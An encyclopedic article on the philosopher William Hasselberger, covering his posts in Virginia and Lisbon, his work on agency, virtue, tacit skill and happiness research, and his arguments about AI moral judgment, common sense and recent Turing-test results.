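# William Hasselberger: career and philosophical work

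## Who is William Hasselberger, and what posts has he held?

William Hasselberger is a philosopher of ethics and action at the Catholic University of Portugal (Universidade Católica Portuguesa) in Lisbon. He is an Associate Professor in the university's Institute for Political Studies and directs its Digital Ethics Laboratory, which researches new technologies and their effects on society. His first papers were about what it is to act for a reason and how people understand one another's actions. Since 2019 he has also written about artificial intelligence, mostly about whether a machine could have the kind of judgment people use every day. He wrote three of those papers with Micah Lott, a philosopher at Boston College. According to his university staff profile, *William Hasselberger*, he was born in Ankara, Turkey, and has lived in various parts of Europe and North America.

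### The terms he works with

Hasselberger uses the language of moral philosophy to discuss questions that computer scientists usually phrase differently, so a few terms from both fields need explaining.

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons, knowing what one is doing and why. A woman who opens a window to let out smoke exercises agency. If she trips and her elbow breaks the pane, the smoke also gets out, but she did not let it out for a reason.

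A virtue is a stable excellence of character, such as courage or honesty. In the Aristotelian tradition, virtue shows in what people notice and feel as well as in what they do. An honest witness, for example, notices when a literally true answer would mislead the court and is uneasy about giving it. Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is sound judgment about what matters and what to do, in a given situation and in life as a whole. Even someone firmly committed to generosity needs it to decide whom to help, how much to give and when to stop.

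Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine whose intelligence covers the same open-ended range of tasks as human intelligence. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every living player. Some researchers use the term more strictly than others. Hasselberger and Lott are among the stricter ones, writing of "truly general, human-level intelligence" in the passage quoted in Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool* (2025).

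Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. It is hard partly because designers must convey to the system what it should pursue, and they can easily leave out something people care about. For example, if a video service trains its software to keep viewers watching, the software may do so by keeping them angry. Hasselberger's older and newer interests both bear on how much of practical wisdom a designer could write down or train into a machine.

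### Virginia

Hasselberger earned his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Virginia. Universidade Católica Portuguesa gives the award date as 1 September 2012 and the dissertation title as "The Ideals of Agency: Autonomy, Sociality, Individuality". His article on agency, autonomy and social intelligibility appeared in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* the same year. His published biographies don't mention a first degree or name his thesis supervisor.

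He stayed on at Virginia in the academic year 2013–14 as a Postdoctoral Fellow at the university's Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, an interdisciplinary centre that studies cultural change. The institute had 53 fellows that year, according to its *Strategic Report 2013–2014*. Seven were postdoctoral, and three of those, including Hasselberger, were philosophers.

The institution's leaders thought that the dominant intellectual and political frameworks were inadequate to the times, and that universities had lost interest in the large questions. They said their most ambitious goal was "to reintroduce basic questions of human flourishing into the academy". "Flourishing" is the usual English translation of Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, a life that goes well as a whole. Hasselberger has since used the word in the titles of his own work.

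At the institute, Hasselberger belonged to the Human Person Working Group, which the sociologist Joseph E. Davis directed. The group started from the idea that every moral, political or social theory contains a picture of what a human being is, even if only implicitly. Its work covered three areas: philosophical anthropology (the philosophical study of human nature), technology and the self, and science and human nature. Within these areas, members studied agency, moral reasoning, character, happiness and the role of shared practices in a good life. The other members included Talbot Brewer, of Virginia's philosophy department, and Matthew Crawford, a senior fellow known for *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, a book defending manual work.

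Hasselberger was in a group that studied technology alongside virtue and agency about five years before he published an article on algorithms and moral judgment. The group's subjects overlap closely with those of his later work, but a membership list cannot show how much the group shaped him.

In February 2020 he returned to the institute to give an invited talk, which the records of Universidade Católica Portuguesa, in Lisbon, list as *The Psychology of Happiness and the Phenomenology of Value*. (Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view.) He also holds a visiting position at the institute, which his Lisbon biographies call either Visiting Fellow or Visiting Researcher. He writes for the institute's magazine, where he published a book review in 2011, before he had his doctorate.

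### Lisbon

Hasselberger's biographies list no post between the Virginia fellowship and the start of 2020, and give no year for his move to Portugal. He published articles in 2017, 2018 and 2019. He was attached to the Lisbon institute by early 2020. The university's record of the February talk in Virginia lists the institute's research centre as his affiliation, and he began co-coordinating a research project in Lisbon that same month.

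The dates of his promotions are also unclear. Universidade Católica Portuguesa lists him as an Assistant Professor in the member list for the research centre's general project, which ran from January 2020 to December 2025. Everywhere else it now calls him an Associate Professor, which in Portugal is the rank between assistant and full professor. The member list is undated, so it shows that he held the lower rank but not when he left it.

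Hasselberger's post is in political studies, though his doctorate and nearly all of his articles are in philosophy. His university consistently lists him in the Institute for Political Studies. His contributor's note in *The Hedgehog Review* describes him, fairly accurately, as "philosopher, professor of politics".

The political theorist João Carlos Espada helped to found the institute in 1996. Hasselberger's colleagues there work on subjects such as security, democratic government and Portuguese foreign policy. Every year they hold a large conference outside Lisbon, the Estoril Political Forum, whose 2025 theme was the future of democracy in the age of artificial intelligence. According to the programme for the 2026 forum, *Independence in an Interdependent World*, Hasselberger spoke on a "Students' Choice" panel about how algorithms and social media influence young people's political choices.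 The panel was in Portuguese, and three undergraduates were the discussants.

The institute's catalogue lists two of his courses. One is *Politics, Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a one-semester course at Universidade Católica Portuguesa that he teaches in English with Inês Gregório, the executive director of the institute's research centre. It carries six of the sixty European credits that make up a full year of study.

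The other, Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Introdução à Política, Filosofia e Economia (PPE)*, is an introduction to politics, philosophy and economics. Students begin with the justification of private property, then study prices, economic planning and the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource ruin it even though each of them acts sensibly. Later they cover entrepreneurship, and they finish with liberty and paternalism. They read Thomas Aquinas, John Locke, Adam Smith, Karl Marx and Friedrich Hayek, as well as recent authors such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that governments may steer people's choices without forbidding any of them. The topic closest to his research is moral character and market activity.

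### The laboratory and other projects

From February 2020 to April 2021, Hasselberger coordinated "Rising Authoritarian Powers and Liberal Democracies: Investment, Technology, Surveillance", a project largely unrelated to the philosophy of action. His co-coordinator was Francisco Proença Garcia, a security specialist who had earlier been a military adviser to Portugal's delegation at NATO, and six scholarship holders worked with them. He and Garcia are both credited on a 2021 publication on authoritarian power, geopolitics and advanced technology. The project's interest in how states use technology fits his post in a politics institute, and he has continued to pursue the subject. In December 2023 he gave a joint talk on AI and geopolitical rivalry with his colleague André Azevedo Alves.

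The Digital Ethics Laboratory is closer to his own interests. The institute has also called it the Laboratory of Ethics and Digital Politics, but its abbreviation, LED, comes from its Portuguese name, Laboratório de Ética Digital. Universidade Católica Portuguesa lists it as a research project running from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2027, with Hasselberger as principal investigator. Its first event was about the ethics of everyday digital surveillance in the home. He planned for the next ones to cover social robots and human relationships, and then AI and the future of military conflict.

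Two of those themes also appear in his publications. An article on AI, human virtues and warfare came out in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2024, and in 2025 the journal *Topoi* accepted a paper by Lott and Hasselberger on love and friendship with AI agents. The laboratory's programme is therefore hard to distinguish from its director's research. He is the only investigator listed in the university's register of projects, while the institute describes the laboratory and its research centre as interdisciplinary teams. The laboratory's known activities are talks and discussions rather than experiments.

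Hasselberger gives some of those talks to people outside philosophy. On 7 November 2025 he spoke on "AI and Relational Ethics" at a two-day meeting on the mental health of children and adolescents, according to Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *LED* (2025). The audience were practising psychologists, therapists and psychiatrists, who discussed topics including the effects of digital technology on their young patients. In April 2023 he joined two other speakers for a session on virtue and the ethics of precision medicine, which fits treatment to the individual patient's biology. He also gave two talks that year under the heading "Automated Virtual Utopias?", on what would become of human life in a world of intelligent machines.

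From January 2023 to January 2025, Hasselberger was one of fourteen researchers, under three coordinators, on a project at the university about communication and artificial intelligence. He is also vice-president of the university's research ethics commission for technology, the social sciences and the humanities. Such commissions review planned studies, especially those involving human participants or personal data, before researchers may begin them.

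### The Catholic universities' working group

Hasselberger and Lott also chair a working group of the Strategic Alliance of Catholic Research Universities (SACRU), a network of Catholic universities that cooperate in research and teaching. The Humane Technology Lab, an Italian research centre, announced in *SACRU Working Group AI* that it would take part. At the time, the alliance had eight members: Boston College, the Catholic University of Portugal, and universities in Australia, Brazil, Chile, Italy, Japan and Spain. It has since admitted the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Colombia.

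The group is titled "Artificial Intelligence: Agency and the Human Person", a topic that would also have suited a session of the working group in Virginia ten years earlier. Its chairs draw on philosophy, psychology, cognitive science, computer science, machine learning, sociology, history and ethics. The list does not include theology, which suggests that a Catholic network need not work from Catholic doctrine.

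In 2024, at the suggestion of Pope Francis, the alliance and a Vatican foundation, Centesimus Annus Pro Pontifice, began a joint study of AI's effects on industry, finance, education and communication, coordinated by Anna Maria Tarantola. Hasselberger is a co-author of the resulting book, *Artificial Intelligence and Care of Our Common Home*, according to Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *SACRU presents new book on Artificial Intelligence with contributions from 16 researchers*. The contributors, who came from nine countries, discuss the inequalities that AI can produce and the conditions for using it responsibly, which are more practical subjects than those of his papers with Lott. Before the book's presentation in Rome, the participants met Francis's successor, Leo XIV, who called their research "a truly valuable contribution".

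Hasselberger is co-writing another book, provisionally titled *What's the Good in AI? Intelligence, Relationships, and Embodied Flourishing*, according to the biography he supplied for the Estoril Political Forum (2026). The phrase "Embodied Flourishing" comes from concerns he had in Virginia, before any of his work was about machines.

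## What did he argue about action, virtue and skill?

Most of Hasselberger's philosophical work on subjects other than AI is in five papers published between 2012 and 2022. Four are about what makes an action a person's own, how other people understand it, and what kind of knowledge goes into doing it well. The last is about happiness. In all five he objects to theories that the important part of human life consists of states inside the head.

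One example, which is not his, fits all five papers. Marta is at a dinner with friends, one of whom, Daniel, lost his father a month ago. He says he is fine, but he laughs a moment late and keeps straightening the cutlery. When the others leave, Marta stays and starts washing up, so that he can talk if he wants to.

### Making sense to other people

An autonomous person governs her own actions. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*. In Harry Frankfurt's influential account, autonomy depends on the structure of a person's desires. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't is not governing himself when he takes it, because he does not endorse the desire that moves him. Michael Bratman gives a similar role to a person's plans and policies. In both theories,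 an attitude counts as the person's own because of its place in her psychology, regardless of what the attitude is about.

In *Agency, autonomy, and social intelligibility* (2012), Hasselberger argued that attitudes can play this role and still lead to behaviour that nobody can make sense of. Suppose Marta, visiting Daniel, turns his books round so their spines face the wall. She doesn't find this pretty, funny or useful, and it is neither a protest nor a ritual. She wants to do it, is glad she wants to, and has a settled policy of doing it in every house she visits. She is autonomous by the structural tests, yet most people would think something had gone wrong with her.

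Hasselberger concluded that an autonomous person must act from a point of view that others could, in principle, at least minimally understand. They must be able to see something good in the action, given the practices and values they know. A causal explanation is not enough, because a neurologist might trace the book-turning to a brain injury without seeing any point in it. In a note to his next paper, Hasselberger linked this condition to Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* reshaped the philosophy of action in the 1950s. She held that the question "What for?" comes to an end when the answer shows what seemed desirable about the action, as "He might want to talk" does but "so that the spines face the wall" does not.

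An action can be intelligible without being admirable, since anyone can understand a thief who wants money. Requiring intelligibility still limits what can count as autonomous, and many philosophers want no such limit. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, explains that structural theories are attractive because they avoid disputed claims about value and do not invite paternalism. Most people think it wrong to overrule an autonomous adult for her own good. If her autonomy depends on making sense to others, she may lose that protection when they cannot understand her, a risk that is greatest for eccentrics and dissenters.

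The words "minimally" and "in principle" soften the condition. Anderson (2003), in *Autonomy and the Authority of Personal Commitments*, had earlier made a similar criticism of Frankfurt, and added that people continually contest the norms of what makes sense. A dissenter can therefore bring others to see the point of what she does. But it is hard to say what "in principle" covers. Even the book-turning may meet the condition if it is enough that some imaginable community could understand it. If the agent's actual neighbours must be able to understand the action, the first people to refuse military service may fail the condition.

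Knutzen also criticises the structural theories, partly because they cannot explain why autonomous people are responsible for what they do. Knutzen favours the view that an autonomous person must be able to recognise and respond to genuine reasons. This differs from Hasselberger's condition, because a community can understand a bad reason and fail to understand a good one. Hadisi (2024) holds that autonomy consists in practical understanding, which emphasises what the agent understands about her own action.

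If autonomy depends on being understandable, it matters how people understand one another, which Hasselberger examined in *Human Agency, Reasons, and Inter-subjective Understanding* (2013). He opposed the Standard Story of action, which Donald Davidson made famous. It holds that an action is a bodily motion caused by the right mental states, typically a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On this view, Marta wants to comfort Daniel and believes that staying will help, and these two states cause her to stay.

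Suppose another guest, Rui, looks back from the door. On the Standard Story, he strictly sees only a body moving at a sink, and he has to work out which beliefs and desires lie behind the motion. Some theorists think he does this by applying a theory of how minds work, others by simulating Marta's state of mind in his own. Hasselberger replied that Rui simply sees Marta helping. He quoted Wittgenstein's remark that we describe a face immediately as sad, rather than seeing it contort and then inferring grief. Inference looks even less plausible when people act together, as in a jazz band, because a listener would need beliefs about what each player believes about the others.

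He also argued that the inferences could never get started. Rui would first have to pick out what is relevant in the scene, such as Marta's glance at Daniel, and ignore what is not, such as the colour of the sponge. If that took another inference, he would need evidence for that one too, and so on without end. At some point he must be able to see what is significant without inferring it. Hasselberger called this ability "knowledge-how", following the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true.

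Anscombe also gave him a different account of reasons. In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is poisoning the Nazi leaders in the house. Each "because" explains an action as part of a larger one already under way, and neither refers to an event in the man's mind. People tend to mention the mind when something is wrong. For example, "He is writing on the blackboard because he's teaching a lesson" is a normal explanation, but "because he believes he's teaching a lesson" suggests that there is no class.

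Hasselberger argued that people can see each other's actions, not only their movements, even though they sometimes make mistakes. For example, an observer may think a performance artist with fake food is eating. Hasselberger held that such a mistake is a breakdown in the ability to see actions, and that philosophers should not model the successful cases on the breakdowns.

Davidson's challenge is harder to meet. Suppose Marta has two reasons to stay. She wants to keep Daniel company, and she wants to avoid sharing a taxi with Rui. Either would make sense of her staying, but she may have acted on only one of them. For Davidson, the real reason is the one that caused the action. Hasselberger accepted that reasons are causes in the weak sense that they are relevant to the explanation, and objected only to treating them as items inside the agent that set the body moving. But this does not settle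 what makes one of Marta's reasons relevant and the other irrelevant. A follower of Anscombe could appeal to Marta's own knowledge of what she is doing, though people often deceive themselves about this.

Sinigaglia and Butterfill's *Motor Representation and Knowledge of Skilled Action* (2020) suggests a rival explanation of what Rui can see. They conjecture that people who are good at an action also learn more from watching it, because doing and watching involve the same motor representations, which are inner states directed at the outcome of a movement. Hasselberger had considered a reply of this kind. He objected that a mere mechanism could not get things right or wrong in the way a perceptive person does, and that such perceptiveness is a form of intelligence. He may be right, but a mechanism could still make that intelligence possible.

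He thanked Talbot Brewer and Matthew Crawford, among others, for comments on the paper. Both were from the working group in Virginia, and his thanks are better evidence of the group's influence on him than its membership list.

### Virtue as a skill

Rui could see what Marta was doing. Marta had seen something less obvious, that Daniel needed company even though he said he was fine. She did not reason her way to this, and she might struggle to explain how she knew.

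Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition often compare virtues with practical skills such as carpentry and sailing. Both come from experience and give people knowledge of how to act well that no set of rules captures. Hasselberger (2017), in *Knowing More than We Can Tell*, thought the comparison promising but found a puzzle in it. Skilled and virtuous people often act without deliberating, so what makes these actions more intelligent than reflexes?

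Snellen (2023) calls this problem the "automaticity challenge" and discusses the philosopher Julia Annas's answer. Annas compares virtue to the kind of skill that remains intelligent after it has become automatic, and holds that people with such a skill can explain what they are doing and why. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argued nearly the opposite, that experts respond directly to the situation and that reflection tends to spoil their performance. Both views are hard to apply to Marta. She may not count as virtuous if she has to be able to explain herself, as Annas requires, but if no thought of any kind enters into her staying, it is hard to see why she deserves credit for it.

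Hasselberger's solution was to separate understanding something from being able to state it. Marta's perception of Daniel involves concepts, since she sees him as grieving and not as tired or drunk. But she doesn't have to put this into words, and she couldn't put all of it into words. This kind of knowledge is tacit, meaning that people show it in what they do but can't fully state it. Hasselberger's title echoes Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea. Polanyi's standard example was recognising a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say how.

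A virtuous person can still put some of what they know into words. Marta can say "he laughed too late", and someone else who was at the table may then see it too. But she can't give strangers a rule to follow, because people laugh late for many reasons, and on another evening the kind thing might be to go home. Hasselberger holds that ethics shares such limits with other skilled activities, and he later drew on these limits in his argument against moral algorithms.

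The comparison with skill is weakest on motive. Aristotle observed that an expert who makes a mistake on purpose is still an expert, whereas someone who does wrong on purpose is not virtuous. A con man might notice Daniel's grief as quickly as Marta and use it to borrow money. Hasselberger points out that skilled people also appreciate value, as when a musician hears that a phrase is beautifully played. This makes skill more like virtue, but caring about doing something well is still different from caring about Daniel.

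Tacit knowledge is also hard to check. An employer who "just sees" that a candidate is untrustworthy may be perceptive or prejudiced, and the two can feel the same to the employer. Annas's view deals with this problem better because she expects people to give reasons that others can examine. Sailors can more safely do without reasons because their mistakes soon show, while mistakes in ethics may never come to light. Stichter, in *Virtue as a Skill*, adds that defenders of the comparison need evidence that people develop virtues in the way they acquire skills. Descriptions of skilled people's experience cannot supply that evidence.

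Even if Marta's knowledge is tacit, a defender of the Standard Story could say that it is in her head and that the washing-up is its effect. In *Propositional attitudes and embodied skills in the philosophy of action*, Hasselberger (2018) attacked this way of dividing mind from movement, which he called propositionalism. A propositional attitude is a mental state whose content can be stated in a sentence, such as believing that it is raining or hoping that it will stop. Propositionalists hold that everything mental about an action lies in attitudes like these, and that the movement itself is mindless.

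Ryle had argued against a similar view. He pointed out that consulting a proposition is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. If acting intelligently always meant consulting a proposition first, then consulting that proposition intelligently would require another one. In 2013 Hasselberger assumed that Ryle was right about know-how and set aside recent attempts to answer him. In 2018 he examined skilled actions in detail instead.

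Suppose Marta's brother also wants to comfort Daniel and believes that staying will help. He stays, but he scrubs the pans loudly and asks Daniel how he is *really* feeling. The belief and desire they share explain why Marta stayed, but do not fully explain why her staying helped. She does better because she keeps adjusting the pace of her washing, her tone and the length of her silences to Daniel. Hasselberger thinks this adjustment is itself an exercise of understanding, and that it takes place in the bodily activity.

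Defenders of the Standard Story can respond by adding more detailed inner states. *Motor intentions and non-observational knowledge of action* discusses a similar attack by the philosopher Markos Valaris, who argued in 2015 that the intentions in the Standard Story are too coarse to explain how much people know about their own actions without observing themselves. A motor intention would specify Marta's movements in much more detail than an intention to comfort Daniel. If such states guide her hands and voice, and her brother lacks some of them, the difference between the siblings is an inner one after all.

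This reply gives up part of propositionalism, because the content of a motor state need not be expressible in a sentence. But it keeps the idea Hasselberger set out to refute, that the mind directs and the body carries out. He could answer that Marta responds to Daniel as she goes along, so nothing inside her fixes her movements in advance. The defender could reply that her inner states change just as fast. It is hard to see how even a very detailed description of skilled action could decide between them.

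### What happiness research leaves out

Marta goes home late and sad. Staying may have lowered her wellbeing by the measures that many happiness researchers use, yet few people would think she had spent the evening badly. In *Laboratory Happiness or Human Flourishing* (2022, first published online in 2021), Hasselberger examined the concept behind those measures, "subjective psychological wellbeing". He argued that it depends on disputed philosophical assumptions about agency, pleasure, emotion and value, although its supporters present it as neutral science that rests only on psychology, surveys and brain research. He allowed that the concept may suit some limited purposes, but objected to making it the main guide to personal decisions and public policy. The economist Richard Layard, for example, considers subjective happiness the only good that most people would accept as an end in itself.

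Layard and other happiness researchers cite Jeremy Bentham as an inspiration. Bentham proposed calculating the value of a pleasure from seven variables, including intensity, duration and the number of people it affects. He held that push-pin, a simple children's game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Hasselberger contrasted this with Aristotle's view that pleasures differ in kind and that a pleasure's worth depends on the worth of the activity. By Bentham's calculation, one person's enjoyment of Daniel's company could get the same score as another person's enjoyment of his humiliation.

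Researchers also commonly treat emotions as simply positive or negative, and on one standard questionnaire, people rate theirs on a five-point scale. But emotions are usually about something. Daniel's grief is about his father, and although it would lower his score, he would not be better off feeling nothing. Hasselberger cites attempts to set in advance how many weeks of grief are healthy before a bereaved person returns fully to work. He grants that the motive may be kind, but says many people find the method disturbing or even grotesque.

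His argument is vulnerable because he uses "happiness" and "wellbeing" interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "happiness": a value term close to "flourishing", and a purely descriptive term for a psychological state, like "tranquility". His criticism applies to Layard, but not to a psychologist who measures happiness in the descriptive sense without claiming that it is all there is to a good life, just as a doctor can measure blood pressure without claiming that it is all there is to health.

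Wellbeing research is also broader than Hasselberger's main target. *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (Alexandrova 2018) describes three traditions, which measure the balance of positive and negative emotions, people's satisfaction with their lives, and flourishing or good functioning. Hasselberger acknowledges in a note that Martin Seligman, a leading figure in positive psychology, later added engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment to positive emotion in his theory. Marta's evening would do better by that standard. But Seligman still maintains that all five can be rigorously measured, so part of Hasselberger's worry remains, because a questionnaire may not distinguish a good friendship from one that people merely rate highly.

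Fumagalli, in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, wants researchers to combine the best parts of two approaches to defining and measuring wellbeing. One begins from a philosophical theory of what wellbeing is, and the other adjusts theories and measurements to fit each other. They would then have to state their philosophical assumptions openly, which would meet Hasselberger's objection to the claim of neutrality.

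## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence?

Hasselberger's interest in digital technology goes back at least to 2011, when he reviewed Nicholas Carr's *The Shallows* for *The Hedgehog Review*, the Virginia institute's magazine. The book is about what the internet does to people's brains. A year later the magazine ran his essay "Human Agency and the Ethics of Meaningful Work". Universidade Católica Portuguesa lists nothing more by him on technology until 2019. In between, he published the papers on action, virtue and skill, and reviewed two books on moral philosophy.

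None of his published biographies explains why he then took up artificial intelligence, but he did so at the Virginia institute, where he gave an invited talk, *Ethics Beyond Computation*, in May 2019. An article with the same title came out in the winter 2019 issue of the journal *Social Research*. Joseph E. Davis, who had directed Hasselberger's working group in Virginia, edited the issue with Paul Scherz. Scherz later spoke alongside Hasselberger at the 2023 session on precision medicine, according to the Catholic University of Portugal. Davis may well have suggested the subject to Hasselberger, but there is no record of it.

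Hasselberger's earlier philosophy may explain his interest in artificial intelligence. By 2017 he held that good people know more than they can put into rules, which would give him reason to distrust a program meant to make moral decisions by rule. He also thinks that virtue shows in what people notice, which may be why he worries about devices that compete for their attention. His contributor page at *The Hedgehog Review* quotes an essay he wrote on augmented reality, which overlays digital images on what the user sees. He wrote that it "redirects our attention" as well as adding to what people perceive. These connections are inferences from his writing, not reasons he has given.

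### Moral judgment by formula

Most contributors to *Social Research*'s *Persons Without Qualities* (2020) were critical of the spread of algorithms. One of them traced enthusiasm for algorithms to an old ideal of certain, objective knowledge rather than to how well they work. Hasselberger wrote about "morality algorithms", attempts to put moral norms into code. The best-known example is the "death algorithm" of a self-driving car, which would decide whom to endanger when the car can't avoid a crash.

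Hasselberger first wanted to know whether an algorithm could capture moral judgment at all. A programmer can give a self-driving car numbers for how many people are in danger and how likely each is to die. Drawing on Aristotle, Hasselberger argued that many of the "inputs" to moral deliberation are not quantities, including the features of the situation that matter, its context, and the right standard for judging it. For example, a microphone could time a man's late laugh to the millisecond, but the delay means something only because he is grieving and trying to hide it.

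A defender of machine ethics could answer that a computer also stores a photograph of Daniel's face as numbers. A system that learns from many such scenes doesn't need a programmer to put a number on grief or write a rule for it. So Hasselberger's argument is stronger against moral rules and weights written by hand, as in the car example, than against systems that learn from examples. Even with those systems, though, someone has to choose the standard by which training counts one answer as better than another, and that choice is a moral judgment.

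He also asked whether people *should* rely on such algorithms, even if they worked. If an app had heard the late laugh and told Marta to stay, she would have done the right thing, but only by following an instruction. Hasselberger distinguished doing something by formula from doing it because one understands what is good, worthwhile or justified about it. He insisted that this was a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. In Marta's case, understanding why she stayed would let her know when to leave if Daniel started to look tired of company, without having to check the app again.

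This second argument doesn't depend on how good the algorithm is, so it will hold up better as algorithms improve. But it doesn't fully support his subtitle's claim that we "can't (and shouldn't)" replace human moral judgment. People often act well on advice they don't fully understand, and a nurse who follows a checklist in an emergency may save more patients than one who trusts her instincts. Hasselberger gave a good reason to count the loss of understanding as a drawback, but whether the benefits outweigh it will vary from case to case.

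### Common sense and the coffee mug

In summer 2021 *The New Atlantis*, an American magazine about science and society, published Hasselberger's long review essay *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* It reviewed *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by Erik Larson, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur. Larson (2021) attacked the belief that human-level AI is coming and only the date is uncertain. He thought such AI might be possible one day, but only with a scientific breakthrough that nobody knew how to make.

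Larson's case relies on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from observed cases. Abduction is a leap to a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Larson's most colourful example comes from Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Murders in the Rue Morgue". The police cannot make sense of a double murder with a body stuffed up a chimney, valuables left in plain sight and a voice in a language no witness can identify. The detective, Dupin, guesses that the killer was an orangutan, which explains these details. No rule led him to this guess, and he had no stock of similar cases to generalise from.

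Early AI programs worked by deduction from rules that experts had written by hand. Machine-learning systems work by induction, finding patterns in large amounts of data. Larson argued that neither can reason as Dupin did, and that people do so all the time in small ways. Hasselberger illustrated this with a sentence from the philosopher John Haugeland: "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Nearly everyone takes "it" to be the raincoat, because nobody puts a dry raincoat in a wet bathtub.

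Hasselberger found much of this persuasive but thought that Larson had not gone far enough. Abduction still solves problems that have a definite goal, such as finding the killer or working out what "it" refers to, and Hasselberger pointed out that engineers could imagine training an algorithm towards such a goal. He thought the harder cases for a machine were activities with no fixed goal, such as making a friend, reading a novel or having a conversation. Two people may start talking in a lift to pass the time, find that they share an interest, and end up having a conversation that neither had planned.

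He made a similar point with the coffee mug on his desk. He knows that it will break if he drops it from the window, that it weighs less than Saturn, and that his wife would not want it for her birthday. The list has no end, and most of these facts had never crossed his mind before he wrote the essay. Some AI researchers have tried to store as many such facts as possible in a database. But when a gust of wind ruffles his papers, the only fact about the mug that matters is that it can serve as a paperweight. He doesn't go through the other facts and reject them, and he doesn't consider the crumbs on the table. For Hasselberger, common sense is mainly this ability to see what is relevant. A bigger database would make that harder, because it would contain more facts to ignore.

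The essay's most ambitious argument is about what philosophers call thick concepts, such as betrayal, generosity and cruelty, which describe and evaluate at once. To call an act a betrayal is to say roughly what happened and also that it was a particular kind of wrong. Hasselberger argued that nobody can follow Shakespeare's *Othello* without such concepts, because the play would be just one event after another. A reader has to see that Othello loves Desdemona, or thinks he does, that Iago is lying to him out of bitterness, and that Othello feels grief and shame after killing her.

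He then argued that a machine cannot acquire these concepts by learning to sort examples of love from examples of jealousy. People know "from the inside" why love matters, because it affects their own lives. Hasselberger agreed with Haugeland, who wrote that "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." People can also understand love more or less deeply. Readers still ask whether Othello really loved Desdemona or was only infatuated, and no set of correctly labelled examples will settle the question.

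The appeal to knowledge "from the inside" can't mean that people must have felt each emotion they understand, because a reader who has never been jealous can still follow *Othello*. Hasselberger could say that such a reader has at least cared about something and feared losing it. That requirement is more plausible, but it is also very general, which makes it harder to connect with success or failure at any particular task.

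### What later models have changed

Hasselberger supported his argument with claims about what machines could do in 2021. He followed Larson in saying that ambiguity, irony, narrative and natural conversation "remain exceedingly difficult for AI", and he quoted Larson's description of machine reading comprehension as "pitiful". These claims are now out of date. Current chatbots easily handle the example of the raincoat in the bathtub, and they will suggest the mug when asked what on the desk could hold down some papers.

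The change is easiest to measure in conversation, because researchers have kept running the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Hasselberger thought a properly run Turing test was still a serious challenge. He dismissed a famous success from 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges. Each conversation lasted five minutes, and the chatbot's persona, an unruly Ukrainian teenager writing in a foreign language, gave an excuse for its odd answers.

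In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) report two randomised experiments in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that 126 students took part in one and 158 people recruited online in the other. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, about as often as the real people it was paired with, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

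The two modern models did this well only when the researchers told them to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. This looks a little like Goostman's trick, since judges don't expect long or polished answers from such a person. But Goostman only had to fool some of the judges, whereas GPT-4.5 beat a real human in direct comparison. Longer conversations didn't help the judges much. Dolan describes a repeat of the experiment in which 205 new participants had fifteen-minute conversations and took GPT-5 for the human 59% of the time.

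Bergen suggested that the models lacked "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like", according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A newer experiment casts doubt on that. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described the game to ChatGPT 5.2 and had it write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, with no time limit, and expected the model to fail because its training data would have contained far less Finnish than English. Over 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. That is too few games to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine, but the judges clearly didn't find it easy. They did worst when they relied on slang and casual grammar as signs of a human.

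Segersven and Henttonen also mention a result that fits Hasselberger's view better. In an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, the model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. This is consistent with the idea that some things can be known only through experience. The Finnish games don't support that idea, because judges did no better than chance when they looked for signs of a body and physical surroundings, although only 14 of the 178 judgments were of this kind.

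Strangers chatting for a few minutes are very different from the friendships Hasselberger had in mind. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, came closer by testing whether a machine could imitate a particular person to people who knew that person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages. When friends and colleagues had to choose between the system and a human friend imitating the researcher, they chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the choice was between the system and the real researcher, they chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing. The experiment also left out much of what friends talk about, because players had to stick to set topics, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could not quiz each other about shared memories.

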